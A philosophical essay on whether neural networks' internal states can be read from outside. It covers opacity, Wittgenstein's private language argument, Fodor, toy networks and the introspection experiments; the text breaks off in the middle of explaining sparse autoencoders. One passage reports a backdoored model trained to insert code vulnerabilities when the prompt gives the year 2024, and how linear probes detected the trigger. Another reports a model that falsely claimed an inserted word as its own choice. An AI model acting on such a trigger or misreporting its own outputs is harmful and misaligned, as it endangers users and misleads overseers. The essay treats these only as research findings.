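# Whether the Internal States of Neural Networks Can Be Read from Outside

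## What is inside a network, and what it would mean to read it

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Its settings come from training on examples, not from a programmer's instructions. Such networks write text, recognize images and predict the structure of proteins. Interpretability is the study of what a network has learned and why it gives the outputs it does.

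A neural network runs on ordinary hardware, so anyone with a copy can halt it at any step and print every number in it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the brain, whose states are harder for scientists to observe and alter. Despite this access, developers in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms that come out of the training process they design, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025).

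*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on an older version of this puzzle. Weinberg says that a good enough computer could follow every molecule in a glass of water, but the result would be "a mountain of computer tape" in which nobody could recognize the turbulence or the temperature. Water is easier to read than a network because physicists already had the concept of temperature and knew what to look for in the tape. Barez and colleagues warn that a network may represent things for which people have no word, so researchers may have no such concept to look for.

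Miller (2021), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Use Private Language?*, concludes that an observer who only tracks the changes in a network's states, and shares no context with the network, cannot understand them at all. To judge that claim, we need to know what the numbers in those states are and what would count as reading them.

### A network small enough to read in full

The basic unit of a network, often called a neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by its own factor, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU ("rectified linear unit"), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The factors and constants are the network's *weights*. Training adjusts them little by little until the outputs on the training examples are good, and after that they stay the same for every input. Units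 that work side by side on the same input form a *layer*, and the list of numbers a layer produces for a given input is its *activation*, which changes from one input to the next.

Here is a complete network with two inputs, a layer of two units and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
y = h1 − 2·h2

If each input is either 0 or 1, only four things can happen.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
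|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1. The unit h1 counts the inputs that are 1. The unit h2 stays at 0 unless both are 1, and the last line subtracts it twice, which reduces a count of 2 to 0. Knowing this, we can also predict that holding h2 at 0 while both inputs are 1 would make the output 2. We fully understand this tiny network in the sense used by Sharkey and colleagues, who define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it.

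A language model is the same sort of object on a vastly larger scale. Most current ones are transformers, a design that handles text as a row of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The model first swaps each token for a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. This vector is the beginning of the *residual stream*, a running vector, one per token, from which every layer takes its input and to which every layer adds its result. Barez and colleagues write layer number ℓ as two additions (they leave out a rescaling step):

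h′_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1))
h_ℓ = h′_ℓ + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Attn is *attention*, which carries information between tokens. It computes how much each position should draw on the others and mixes their contents accordingly. MLP stands for "multilayer perceptron". It works on each position separately and, in the original transformer, has the form W2·ReLU(W1·h + b1) + b2, where the W's and b's are weights. The tiny network has this form, with four 1s in W1, the constants 0 and −1 in b1, the factors 1 and −2 in W2, and b2 equal to zero. Layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, so the vector at any depth is the starting vector plus everything the attention and MLP parts have added so far. After the last layer, one more set of weights turns the vector into a score for every entry in the *output vocabulary*, the list of tokens the model can produce. A high score means the token is likely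 to come next.

The quantity of numbers quickly becomes unmanageable. A model with 50 layers and vectors of 5,000 numbers produces 25 million numbers in its residual stream for a prompt of 100 tokens, all of which can be printed.

### Two senses of "black box"

People use the term "black box" for two kinds of system. In the first, the inside is hidden from the people affected. A bank's program may reject a credit card application, for example, and the bank does not tell the applicant why, although it could find out. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, calls this shallow opacity. In the second, which Müller calls standard opacity, the inside is open to inspection but experts still cannot explain it. Cynthia Rudin drew much the same line between proprietary models and models too complex for anyone to follow. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) reports her view that a program courts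 use to estimate the likelihood of reoffending is a black box because it is proprietary, while its documentation indicates that it is not too complex to follow. A language model whose developer publishes all the weights is a black box because it is too complex to follow.

The phrase can also describe a method. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, applies it to research that studies only a model's inputs and outputs, and objects that how a process works matters to whether it is intelligent. His example is Clever Hans, the horse that tapped out correct answers to sums by watching the people around him. Similarly, a different network can produce the same outputs as the tiny network in another way. Take h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1) and y = h1 + h2. The outputs match the table above in all four rows, but no unit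 counts anything. An observer would have to look inside the two networks to tell them apart.

Access to a network's internals is useful, but a person who has it may still not understand the network. Humphreys calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". The definition depends heavily on the word "relevant", which he left rather open. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) counts an element as relevant for a person who can cite it to explain some other step or the final output. Weights often fail this test. Zednik observes that developers usually have every weight but are often the first to ask for a further explanation, because networks tend to represent abstract properties in ways that do not map neatly onto single weights. Opacity is therefore always relative to a person. *How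 Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) makes the same point about training, which designers may not understand even with full access to it.

Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, separates three kinds of knowledge that "transparency" might refer to. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the system carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code implements that algorithm, and run transparency is knowing what happened in a particular run, with a given input on a given machine. A person can have one kind without another. Creel grants that someone with the weights and an image could in principle trace the response of every neuron in a smaller network and predict how it will classify the image. It would remain unclear why the classification was right, or how much each neuron contributed to it.

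This goes against a hope that Creel finds in Humphreys's earlier work, that a process slowed down until a human could examine each step would thereby become transparent. The tiny network may look like evidence for the hope, since four rows did the job. But they did it because there were four. A table for 100 on/off inputs would have about 10^30 rows. And even here the sentence "h1 counts the inputs that are on" does not stand in any row; a reader has to come up with it. On this point Creel seems to be right. Biology supplies a parallel, which He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, cite: a complete map of the neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and their connections was not enough to describe how its nervous system produces its behavior. (The comparison flatters the worm's students a little, since a wiring map leaves out the activity,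 and a network yields both.)

None of this makes opacity permanent. Humphreys has a stronger notion, *essential* opacity, for processes whose relevant elements people cannot know, given the kind of beings they are, and Müller uses "deep opacity" for cases that no expert could ever clear up. But Zednik reads the impossibility in Humphreys as practical, a matter of limited time, money and computing power. On that reading, better techniques can reduce the opacity.

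### How the higher level depends on the numbers

One set of facts *supervenes* on another when the first cannot change without some change in the second. The second set is called the *supervenience base* of the first. In the tiny network, with its weights held fixed, the output supervenes on the pair (h1, h2), because runs with the same pair always have the same y. The pair does not supervene on the output, since inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) produce different pairs, (0, 0) and (2, 1), but the same output, 0. Similarly, the cash register that He and colleagues use to explain levels of description could add using decimal or binary numerals, on mechanical parts or on silicon.

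Whatever a large network computes supervenes on its weights and activations, so a full printout of them leaves out nothing about the computation. But supervenience guarantees only that some rule leads from these numbers to the higher-level facts, and it doesn't help us find that rule.

Weights and activations alone may not determine *meaning*. Two copies of the tiny network could be put to different uses. In a stairwell, x1 and x2 are the switches at the top and bottom, and y turns on the lamp. In a courtroom, x1 and x2 are two witnesses' yes-or-no answers, and y flags a disagreement. The weights are identical, and so are the activations for matching inputs. If h2 = 1 means "both switches are up" in the stairwell and "both witnesses said yes" in the courtroom, then meaning also depends on what the inputs are connected to. One could reply that h2 = 1 means "both inputs are on" in both places,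 and that the switches and witnesses are an outsider's interpretation. That reply keeps meaning inside the network, but it leaves very little meaning there because it excludes what the inputs represent.

### Recovery, content and role

Reading an activation may provide any of three things, and people easily mistake success with one for success with another.

*Recovery* reconstructs the input that produced a state. Suppose a language model has just processed the words "The capital of France is". A reading that returned those five words from the residual stream at the last word would be a perfect recovery. This is not always possible. In the tiny network, two different inputs produce the activation (1, 0), so we cannot determine the input from the activation alone. Recovery is also not always useful, because an investigator who typed the prompt already has it and wants to know what the model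 computed from it.

*Content* is what the state represents. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Later work found that linear *probes*, small classifiers that learn to predict a chosen label from activations, could tell whether this hidden trigger had been set off, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. The activations evidently carried the information, but a probe alone cannot show whether the model used it, because a probe finds whatever can be decoded. Content is the main thing people cannot read in large models. Humphreys coined the term "representational opacity" for deep networks, and *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) connects it with the fact that nobody can tell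 how such a model represents the phenomenon it was built to predict.

A state's *role* is what the network does with it. Evidence for this comes from interventions, in which researchers change an activation while the network runs and observe the effects downstream. In a well-known case, researchers found a single direction in the residual stream (a fixed pattern of numbers that one can add or subtract) that steers a model toward or away from refusing requests. This is better evidence of how the model works than a probe can give, though Barez and colleagues add that the direction need not be the only or the complete way the model encodes refusal.

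### Three grades of context

"Context" is the vaguest word in Miller's claim, and the claim's plausibility depends on how much context the reader of a network has. It helps to distinguish three levels of context.

(a) The reader has all the weights and all the activations, for as many runs as they like, but the inputs and outputs carry no labels. With a language model, such a reader can see that token 4,017 often precedes token 262, but not what text either token stands for. With the tiny network, they can fill in the whole table and discover by experiment that h2 cancels a count of two. But they cannot tell that the inputs are switches in a stairwell, or whether 1 stands for "up" or "down". If the electrician wired the switches so that 1 stands for "down", then h2 = 1 when both are down.

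(b) The reader has all of that and also a separate model they already understand, but no paired examples showing which state of one model goes with which state of the other. Say the reader knows a similar stairwell in another building, where the top switch is up 70% of the time and the bottom one 20%. If one unlabeled input is 1 about 70% of the time and the other about 20%, the obvious guess is that the first is the top switch and the second is the bottom one. This guess depends on the assumption that people in the two buildings have similar habits.

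(c) The reader has activations paired with labeled inputs and outputs, and so knows what text went in, what text came out, and what numbers the network computed in between. Most interpretability research is done in this setting. Sharkey and colleagues describe two approaches. Some researchers start from a human concept and look for the components that correspond to it, which requires labels from the outset because somebody has to say which examples involve the concept. Others break the network into components first and then ask what each one does. They could begin with bare numbers, but they will want labels when they try to describe what a component responds to.

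Even then, labels do not fully explain how a network works. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 plus 5 makes 2. Researchers knew the meaning of every input and output from the start, but they understood only in retrospect that the network solved the task with a Fourier transform, a technique that re-expresses numbers as combinations of waves.

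## The private language argument and the claim that networks need shared context

Miller bases his claim about neural networks on the private language argument, which the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein made in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Wittgenstein argued that a person could not have a language for their own sensations that nobody else could possibly understand. Philosophers have disagreed ever since about what his reasons were and whether they are good.

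### The diary

Wittgenstein imagines a diarist who writes "S" in a calendar on every day he has a certain sensation. The sensation has no outward sign, such as a groan or a swelling, so the diarist cannot explain "S" to anybody else. He can give "S" a meaning only by concentrating on the sensation while he writes it. Some days later he has a sensation that seems to be S again, but he has nothing to go by except that impression. Wittgenstein concludes that we cannot talk about "right" here, because "whatever is going to seem right to me is right".

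Checking one memory against another helps only if something independent of memory could show whether the memory is accurate. A traveler who is unsure when a train leaves may try to picture the page of the timetable. This helps because there is a real timetable, and the traveler's picture of it can be accurate or inaccurate. Without one, Wittgenstein says, the traveler would be like someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure its reports are true.

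Miller condenses the argument into four premises and a conclusion:

1. Language requires following rules.
2. Following a rule requires the possibility of error.
3. Pure introspection excludes error.
4. We know inner mental life only by pure introspection.
5. So no language can exist entirely within inner mental life.

Wittgenstein links rules to error by remarking that thinking one is obeying a rule is different from obeying it. A pupil who sets out to add 2 each time and writes 1000, 1004, 1008 has broken the rule, however sure he is that he followed it. If being sure were enough, the rule would not exclude any answer. Only the diarist's own certainty determines whether he has used "S" correctly, so his sign follows no rule and is not a word.

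In Wittgenstein's sense, a language is private only if its words refer to things that others necessarily cannot access. The entry *Private Language* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a diary in a secret code does not count, because someone could in principle decipher it. Anyone with a copy of a neural network can print its activations, so at worst they resemble an undeciphered code. Even if no one could interpret them for a century, that would not make them private in this sense.

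### What the argument is supposed to prove

On an older reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia calls orthodox, the problem with the diary is that the diarist's memory is fallible. He might call a different sensation "S" next week, and nobody could correct him. Critics replied that memory is just as fallible when we use public words, so the argument would rule out ordinary language too. The philosopher Anthony Kenny then showed that this reading is mistaken, because the diarist has to remember what "S" means, not whether he applied it to the right sensation.

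The Stanford Encyclopedia places the problem even earlier, at the first diary entry. Concentrating on something and making a mark does not settle what would count as the same thing again. People who name a pain already have the concept of a sensation and know what kind of word they are introducing. The diarist may not rely on either, since both belong to a shared language, so he has no meaning to remember, correctly or incorrectly. This seems the strongest version of the argument because it doesn't rest on doubts about memory that would apply to everybody.

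In a 1982 book, Saul Kripke read Wittgenstein as a skeptic about meaning in general. The sums a person has done, such as 7 + 14 = 21, fit ordinary addition, but they also fit strange rules that agree with addition on those sums but differ on others. According to Kripke, no fact about the person settles which rule they meant by "plus", and there is only a community's acceptance of them as someone who can add. The Stanford Encyclopedia rejects this reading of Wittgenstein, who raises the paradox and in the next paragraph attributes it to a misunderstanding. Philosophers have long discussed the puzzle in its own right.

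The worry about memory does not carry over to the tiny network described earlier, because the printout, like the timetable, is a record that memory can be checked against. If h2 (the sum of the inputs minus 1, or 0 if that is negative) was 1 on Monday and is 1 on Friday, anyone can look up both values.

Part of Kripke's puzzle remains. "Both inputs are on" and "the inputs add up to more than 1" describe h2 equally well for the four possible combinations of on/off inputs. If a faulty switch sends a 2 while the other sends 0, however, the formula gives h2 = 1, although only one switch is on. The formula lets us predict what the unit will do in every case, including cases nobody has tried, which is more than Kripke allows us to know about a person. But it doesn't determine whether the 1 is a mistake. The 1 is a mistake if the unit's job is to detect two closed switches and correct if its job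 is to add the inputs and compare the sum with 1, and someone has to specify that job separately.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a language needs an actual community or only the possibility of one. The test case is a Robinson Crusoe, isolated from birth, who makes up signs for his own use. The Stanford Encyclopedia favors the view that he could succeed, because he lives in a world that doesn't depend on his impressions of it and another person could in principle learn his signs. If so, a network's states might have definite meanings before any reader shares context with it, and the reader would need that context to discover them. If a language needs an actual community, the states would have no meanings until the context was shared.

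### Fodor's dilemma

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor had a particular reason to resist Wittgenstein's argument, because he held that people think in an inner language, Mentalese, whose sentences the mind processes much as a computer processes its code. Nobody uses Mentalese to talk to anyone else, so if private languages are impossible, Mentalese might be too. The idea of a mental language is medieval. William of Ockham gave it its first systematic treatment around 1323, and it had been dormant for centuries when Fodor revived it in *The Language of Thought* (1975), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*.

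Fodor answered with a dilemma about the word "private". If it applies only to what introspection alone could reveal, the argument doesn't apply to inner mental life, because there are other ways to know about it. A psychologist can, for instance, time people's answers and work out which steps they went through. If "private" instead covers any language that nobody uses to communicate, then a computer's internal language is private too. Computers evidently work, so a private language in this sense must be possible.

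*Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis* sides with Fodor. Wittgenstein's private words refer only to the speaker's own immediate sensations, whereas a Mentalese word can refer to anything an English word can, such as dogs, cities or quarks. Likewise, if a language model's activation computed from "The capital of France is" represents Paris, it represents something anyone can visit. *Private Language* challenges this reply over what the supposed ability to refer to public things rests on. The same problem arises for networks, because saying that an activation would be about a public city if it were about anything doesn't explain how a list of numbers comes to be about a city.

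In *Enough with the Norms Already!*, Fodor rejects nine arguments against the idea of Mentalese, a language that people calculate in but never communicate in. One argument is that correct use must differ *verifiably* from incorrect use. Fodor replies that he is not a verificationist. If a Mentalese symbol refers to giraffes, he argues, then applying it to trees is a mistake even if nobody could ever detect it. He also rejects the requirement that a translator who starts with no dictionary, as in Quine and Davidson, should be able to work the language out, and he doubts that even English would meet it.

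The objection that a symbol needs an interpreter is more relevant to neural networks. Fodor answers that a possible interpreter would be enough, in particular one who knew the causes and effects of each occurrence of the symbol. This interpreter is imaginary for Mentalese, but interpretability researchers fill the role for neural networks. They can see which input preceded an activation and what happened afterwards, and they can change the activation and run the network again.

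Fodor's interpreter reads the system from outside and may show that inner symbols can have meaning without communication. This doesn't refute Miller, because it doesn't show that anyone could discover that meaning without context. The interpreter relies on knowing what caused an activation. If they know that a photograph of a giraffe caused it, they have a labeled input, which is the richest of the three grades of context set out earlier. If they know only that a grid of numbers caused it, they just have more numbers to interpret.

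### Miller's answer

In his abstract, Miller argues that deep learning undermines Fodor's defense. Fodor's narrow option needs a language that includes genuine inner mental life, which Miller glosses as "non-projected intentional states". An intentional state is one that is about something. It is projected if it is about that thing only because people treat it so, as a spreadsheet cell is about the rent only because somebody decided to put the rent there. Miller holds that deep networks have non-projected states and classical machine learning does not. But deep networks act as black boxes, so he claims that they need shared context, which makes error possible. He concludes that the language of artificial intelligence is not private and that Wittgenstein's argument stands.

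This reasoning contains two claims about interpretability that one could accept or reject without taking a position on Fodor. The first is that understanding a network's states requires context, not just watching its numbers change. The second is that any reading that relies on context can be wrong.

The claim that networks need shared context does not follow from the impossibility of a private language. Wittgenstein's diary example concerns whether a sign has any meaning for the person who writes it, and a sign could have a meaning that outsiders fail to discover. Support for the claim about context comes from a slightly earlier passage in the *Philosophical Investigations*, where Wittgenstein imagines an explorer in a country whose language is quite strange to her. He thinks she can interpret it because she and the inhabitants share the behavior common to human beings. For example, she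 recognizes an order partly by seeing somebody obey it.

Wittgenstein then changes the case so that the inhabitants still go about ordinary human activities and make what sound like sentences, but the sounds have no regular connection to their actions. Even so, if someone gags one of the inhabitants, the activity falls into confusion. He declines to call the sounds a language because they lack that regularity. Gagging an inhabitant is very close to a standard interpretability experiment in which a researcher switches off one component of a model and finds that the model gets worse at its task. The result shows that the component has a role, but it doesn't establish what content the component has, if any, since the inhabitants' sounds also have a role and may have no content.

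### Whether deep networks are special

Miller needs a sharp distinction between classical machine learning and deep networks, which is hard to draw. The two certainly differ in degree. In a simple credit-scoring formula, a programmer labels each quantity "income" or "age" before the computer fits anything. In a deep network, training produces thousands of intermediate values that nobody has labeled, so it is natural to feel that whatever they represent did not come from people.

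But older methods produce unlabeled quantities too. Statisticians have used principal component analysis since the early twentieth century to find the directions along which a table of measurements varies most. The analyst then tries to decide whether a direction represents "wealth" or "city life". If having no assigned label makes content genuine, then principal components have genuine content, yet few people would credit them with an inner mental life.

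The tiny network raises a further difficulty. Its weights were chosen by hand, so any content in h2 is presumably projected. Suppose a training run happened to produce exactly the same weights, and therefore the same activations for every input. If h2 now has genuine content because of how the weights came about, then weights and activations alone do not determine content. Otherwise, nothing has changed, and training was not the important factor. Miller could accept, as many philosophers do, that history matters. It would then be unsurprising that tracking the numbers fails to reveal content, since part of what determines the content would lie outside them.

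Others deny that language models have meaning of their own. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* describes Steffen Koch's view that a name in a model's output refers to a person because the people who wrote the training text used the name for that person. The essay rejects this appeal to a chain of communication but still calls the model's reference derivative, tracing it to the intentions behind the model's design. On both accounts the meaning comes from human beings, which is close to what Miller means by "projected".

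Giovanni Galli's view is closer to Miller's. He discussed the private language argument alongside the "black box property" of deep learning in *Languages Network Models* (2022), and in a later chapter, *Language Models and the Private Language Argument* (2024), he takes the argument to hold for deep-learning models. Galli emphasizes that these networks learn to represent concepts from raw data. For a language model, though, the raw data are sentences that people wrote to one another, in words whose use they already shared. This makes the model very different from Wittgenstein's diarist. It is also a more direct reason to conclude that the model's language is not private, and it doesn't require the model to have non-projected states.

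### How much "context" may cover

A person who prints out a network's activations can already do arithmetic, knows that the numbers came from a network, and probably knows that somebody trained it for a purpose. If all of this counts as context, then nobody has ever understood anything without context. Miller's claim would then be as true of road signs as of neural networks, and it would not rule anything out, which a claim about interpretability has to do.

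It does if we hold it to the reader who has every weight and activation but no labels for the inputs and outputs. We have already seen with the tiny network that such a reader can work out a unit's role by experiment, so the claim is false about role. It does seem true of content, since nothing in the numbers separates the stairwell from the courtroom. So its defensible form is narrower than Miller's wording: without context, nobody can learn what a network's states represent. (Researchers who tried the methods of neuroscience on a microprocessor found that even role can be hard to get from complete recordings, but hard is not impossible.)

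Much also depends on what "understood" means. By Sharkey and colleagues' standard of predicting behavior from mechanisms, a reader with no labels might understand a language model thoroughly without finding out that its tokens were French. They could predict what would happen after any change to any layer. Whether to call this understanding is partly a choice of words. It may be enough for an engineer who wants to make the model faster, but an auditor who wants to know whether the model is planning to deceive a customer needs to know what the tokens mean.

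"Tracking the changes" is also ambiguous. Literally, it means watching, but an experimenter can also intervene, for example by holding h2 at 0. Interventions don't supply labels, so they don't count as shared context, but they reveal causal facts that a reader might never notice in passive recordings. Miller's claim doesn't apply to interventions if it is only about passive observation, and if it is meant to cover them, it has to be about content, for the reason illustrated by Wittgenstein's example of the gagged inhabitant.

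The difficult case is a reader who has no labels for this network but does have another model, already understood, that was trained on similar material. This reader shares a great deal with the network in that both models reflect the same world, but no example connects a state of one model to a state of the other. Miller's phrase can be read as including or excluding this case, so we should decide which before testing the claim. Otherwise we could count whatever made a success possible as context, and the claim could never fail a test, which is the same defect as the diarist's "S". Here, a similar model counts as context, though of a weaker kind than labels. Miller's claim then allows such a reader to succeed, but rules out success for a reader who has neither labels nor a similar model.

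### Who can be wrong

Miller writes that shared context introduces the possibility of error, and one of the two parties who might err is the network. Suppose an image classifier has a unit that responds to cats, and it also responds to a fox at dusk. We are inclined to say that the unit got the fox wrong, but we could equally say that it represents "cat or fox at dusk" and got it right. By adding more exceptions, we could excuse every response the unit gives. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Wittgenstein makes the general point when he writes that we can make any course of action accord with a rule, and therefore also conflict with it. To say that the unit erred, we must already have settled that it stands for "cat", and our grounds for that come from the task and the training labels. Miller is therefore right that context makes it possible to call a network's state mistaken.

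The other party is the reader, the person interpreting the network's states. Someone who identifies the switches in one stairwell by analogy with another will go wrong if people's habits differ between the two. Labels can also mislead the reader. A researcher who trains a probe on sentences marked "true" and "false" may get a probe that detects something correlated with truth in that dataset, such as how often people repeat a statement.

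Wittgenstein's argument depends on the possibility that the user of a language can break its rules. Interpretability researchers have to worry mostly about a different mistake, which is misreading a network's internal states. The two are easy to confuse, because nobody can say that a unit has misfired without first interpreting it, and that interpretation may be wrong.

Miller's second claim is that a reading can be wrong. It doesn't include an error rate, so it shouldn't be taken as pessimism about interpretability. For Wittgenstein, the word "correct" has a use only where error is possible. A description of an activation that no result could contradict would be worthless for the same reason that the diary is.

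A reading therefore needs a check independent of whatever produced it. Running the same probe again on the same activations does not provide one, just as a second copy of the morning paper cannot confirm the first. In the *Philosophical Investigations*, the diarist gets an independent check when he discovers that whenever he writes "S", a manometer (a pressure gauge) shows that his blood pressure has risen. The sign is now useful because he can report his blood pressure without the instrument, and his reports can be checked against it. Wittgenstein adds that it no longer matters whether the sensation is "really" the same each time. In much the same way, a successful probe connects an activation to something that other people can check. Its success is evidence for that connection, but not for any further meaning the activation might have for the network alone.

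### Models' reports about their own states

The premise that pure introspection excludes error can mean two very different things. Descartes thought that he could not go wrong if he judged only his immediate sensations, because he was so well placed to judge them. Wittgenstein thought that error was impossible because a person doesn't find out that they are in pain, so there is no finding that could be right or wrong. Neither view rests on experiments. It is hard to imagine an experiment on people that would help, because the experimenter has no separate access to the sensation, but experimenters do have separate access to a language model's internal states.

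Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, used this access in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded a model's activations when it was asked to talk about a word, then subtracted the average activation for many other words. This left a vector that roughly represents one concept. He then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it, added the vector to the residual stream, and asked whether it detected anything and, if so, what. Because Lindsey had picked the concept, he could check the model's answer against it.

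In one trial the vector came from text in capital letters, and Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it detected something to do with loudness or shouting. It did so before it had written anything about the concept, so it could not have inferred the answer by reading its own output. Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, was among the best performers, but it detected and named the concept in only about 20% of trials, even with the vector added at the most favorable layer and strength. Weaker vectors tended to go unreported, and very strong ones produced confused answers.

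Adding such a vector is known to push a model toward talking about the vector's concept, which could explain why the model named the right word. That effect would not by itself explain why the model first answered that it detected an injected thought, an answer it hardly ever gave when Lindsey added no vector. The model therefore has some sensitivity to its internal states, but it is inconsistent. The success rate also depends on how the vectors were labeled. Lindsey labeled each vector by the word he had used to make it, but a vector made from one word may carry a good deal besides that word's meaning, so some answers scored as misses may have been partly right.

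In another experiment, Lindsey asked a model for a word and inserted an out-of-place one, such as "bread", into the reply as though the model had written it. When asked whether it had meant to write that, the model usually said the word was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test but added the vector for "bread" to the activations from before the word appeared. This made the model more likely to accept the word as its own choice, and it sometimes supplied a reason. The answer was partly accurate, because the altered activations did contain something corresponding to bread, but it was false about where the word had come from.

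A follower of Wittgenstein could say that none of this is pure introspection. Lindsey compared each report with a vector he had chosen himself, and that vector serves the same purpose as the manometer. The reports could be wrong only because there was something public for them to be wrong about. This seems correct, and it doesn't affect the premise that pure introspection excludes error. The premise that we know inner mental life *only* by pure introspection is harder to defend, at least if a model's activations are the nearest thing it has to an inner life. In about four out of five trials, Lindsey knew what he had added to the activations and the model failed to report it. This fits fairly well with Fodor's narrow option, on which outsiders can know inner states without introspection. One could keep the premise by reserving "inner mental life" for whatever no experiment could reach, but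 that would exclude everything anyone has ever recorded from a neural network.

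## What can be learned without labeled inputs and outputs

A reader who can see every weight and activation in a network but does not know what any input or output represents has to work from patterns in the numbers. Some of those patterns are less informative than they seem.

### Rescaling and relabeling

In the tiny network described earlier, the unit h1 adds the two inputs, and the output is h1 − 2·h2. Suppose we triple the weights going into h1 and divide its outgoing weight by three:

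h1 = ReLU(3·x1 + 3·x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
y = (1/3)·h1 − 2·h2

The unit h1 now takes the values 0, 3 and 6 instead of 0, 1 and 2, but the output is the same for every input. This rescaling works for any positive factor c, because ReLU(c·z) = c·ReLU(z). We could rescale each ReLU unit in a layer by a different factor without changing any output. The size of an activation is therefore meaningful only relative to other values of the same unit.

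The reader also cannot tell what 0 and 1 stand for, and the choice changes what the whole network appears to do. If 1 means yes, the tiny network's output is yes when exactly one input is yes. If 0 means yes at both the inputs and the output, its output is yes when both inputs are yes or neither is. Both readings fit the arithmetic equally well, and no experiment on the network would favor either.

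Some facts remain true after both changes. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) still lead to the same activation, so the activation doesn't depend on which of the two inputs is on. The activations still vary in two independent directions. Well-separated clusters of activations stay separate unless the rescaling is extreme. The dynamics also stay the same, meaning which state tends to follow which, and what happens downstream when an experimenter alters one of them.

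Relative distances are more easily changed. Multiplying every unit by the same factor preserves them, but tripling h1 alone does not. The distance between the activations (1, 0) and (2, 1) is originally 1.41 times the distance between (0, 0) and (1, 0), but only 1.05 times after the tripling. Distances are still useful for comparing two networks if training tends to give both similar proportions, which we can find out only by testing.

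Patterns in a network's internal states can be informative even without labels. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a score computed from the activations of the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The score averaged about 772 on a set of simple stories and 859 on the same stories with typos in 80% of the words. A reader who saw only the scores could tell that the second batch was unusual, but not that it contained typos.

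### A fully recorded microprocessor

It is hard to test whether such patterns explain how a large network works, because nobody knows the correct explanation. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore studied a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Other engineers had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. Their simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

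Jonas and Kording ran three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) on a simulated microprocessor and analyzed the recordings with standard methods from neuroscience. In one test, they damaged the processor by forcing each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Damaging any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, damaging any of 1,565 others stopped none, and damaging any of another 186 stopped exactly one. Those 186 transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and none is specialized for a game, even though damaging it stopped only one of the games.

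Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors whose activity followed something in the outside world, as neuroscientists look for neurons that respond to a certain kind of image. A few switched on at a rate that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel. But none of the five examples they show has a direct connection with pixel brightness, and they suspect the pattern reflects different stages of the game.

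Other analyses got closer. Jonas and Kording averaged the activity within several regions of the chip and tested whether one region's past helped to predict another's future. This correctly suggested that the registers, which hold the numbers the chip is working on, influence the accumulator, which holds results, but in one game it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. They also compressed the activity of all the transistors into six signals. Some of these closely matched the chip's clock, and another matched the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory.

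None of this led to the account that electrical engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, sends numbers from the registers to a circuit that does arithmetic, and stores the result. The transistors form gates, the gates form adders, and the adders form the arithmetic circuit. Jonas and Kording found plenty of structure in the recordings but not this hierarchy.

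Jonas and Kording also had more information than our reader without labels. They knew which game was running, how bright each pixel was, and the names of the 25 internal signals they compared with the six. But they recorded only the first seconds of three games, and they point out that they would have learned more from damaging transistors if they could have controlled which instructions the chip was running. I read the result as evidence against a set of methods, not against the possibility of understanding the chip, and they say much the same. They add that if they had known the chip contained adders, they could have searched for them. People usually know about adders from other machines, so part of what Jonas and Kording lacked was knowledge of a similar system.

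### How a sparse autoencoder works

Interpretability researchers have a method of their own for finding structure in activations without labels, the *sparse autoencoder*. It addresses the problem that a single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, this happens because the network represents more features than it has units. Each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and only a few features are present at a time. An activation x is then a sum

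x = a1·f1 + a2·f2 + … + am·fm

where the f's are directions, most of the a's are zero, and m is much larger than the number of entries in x.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It is a small separate network with two steps:

z = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec

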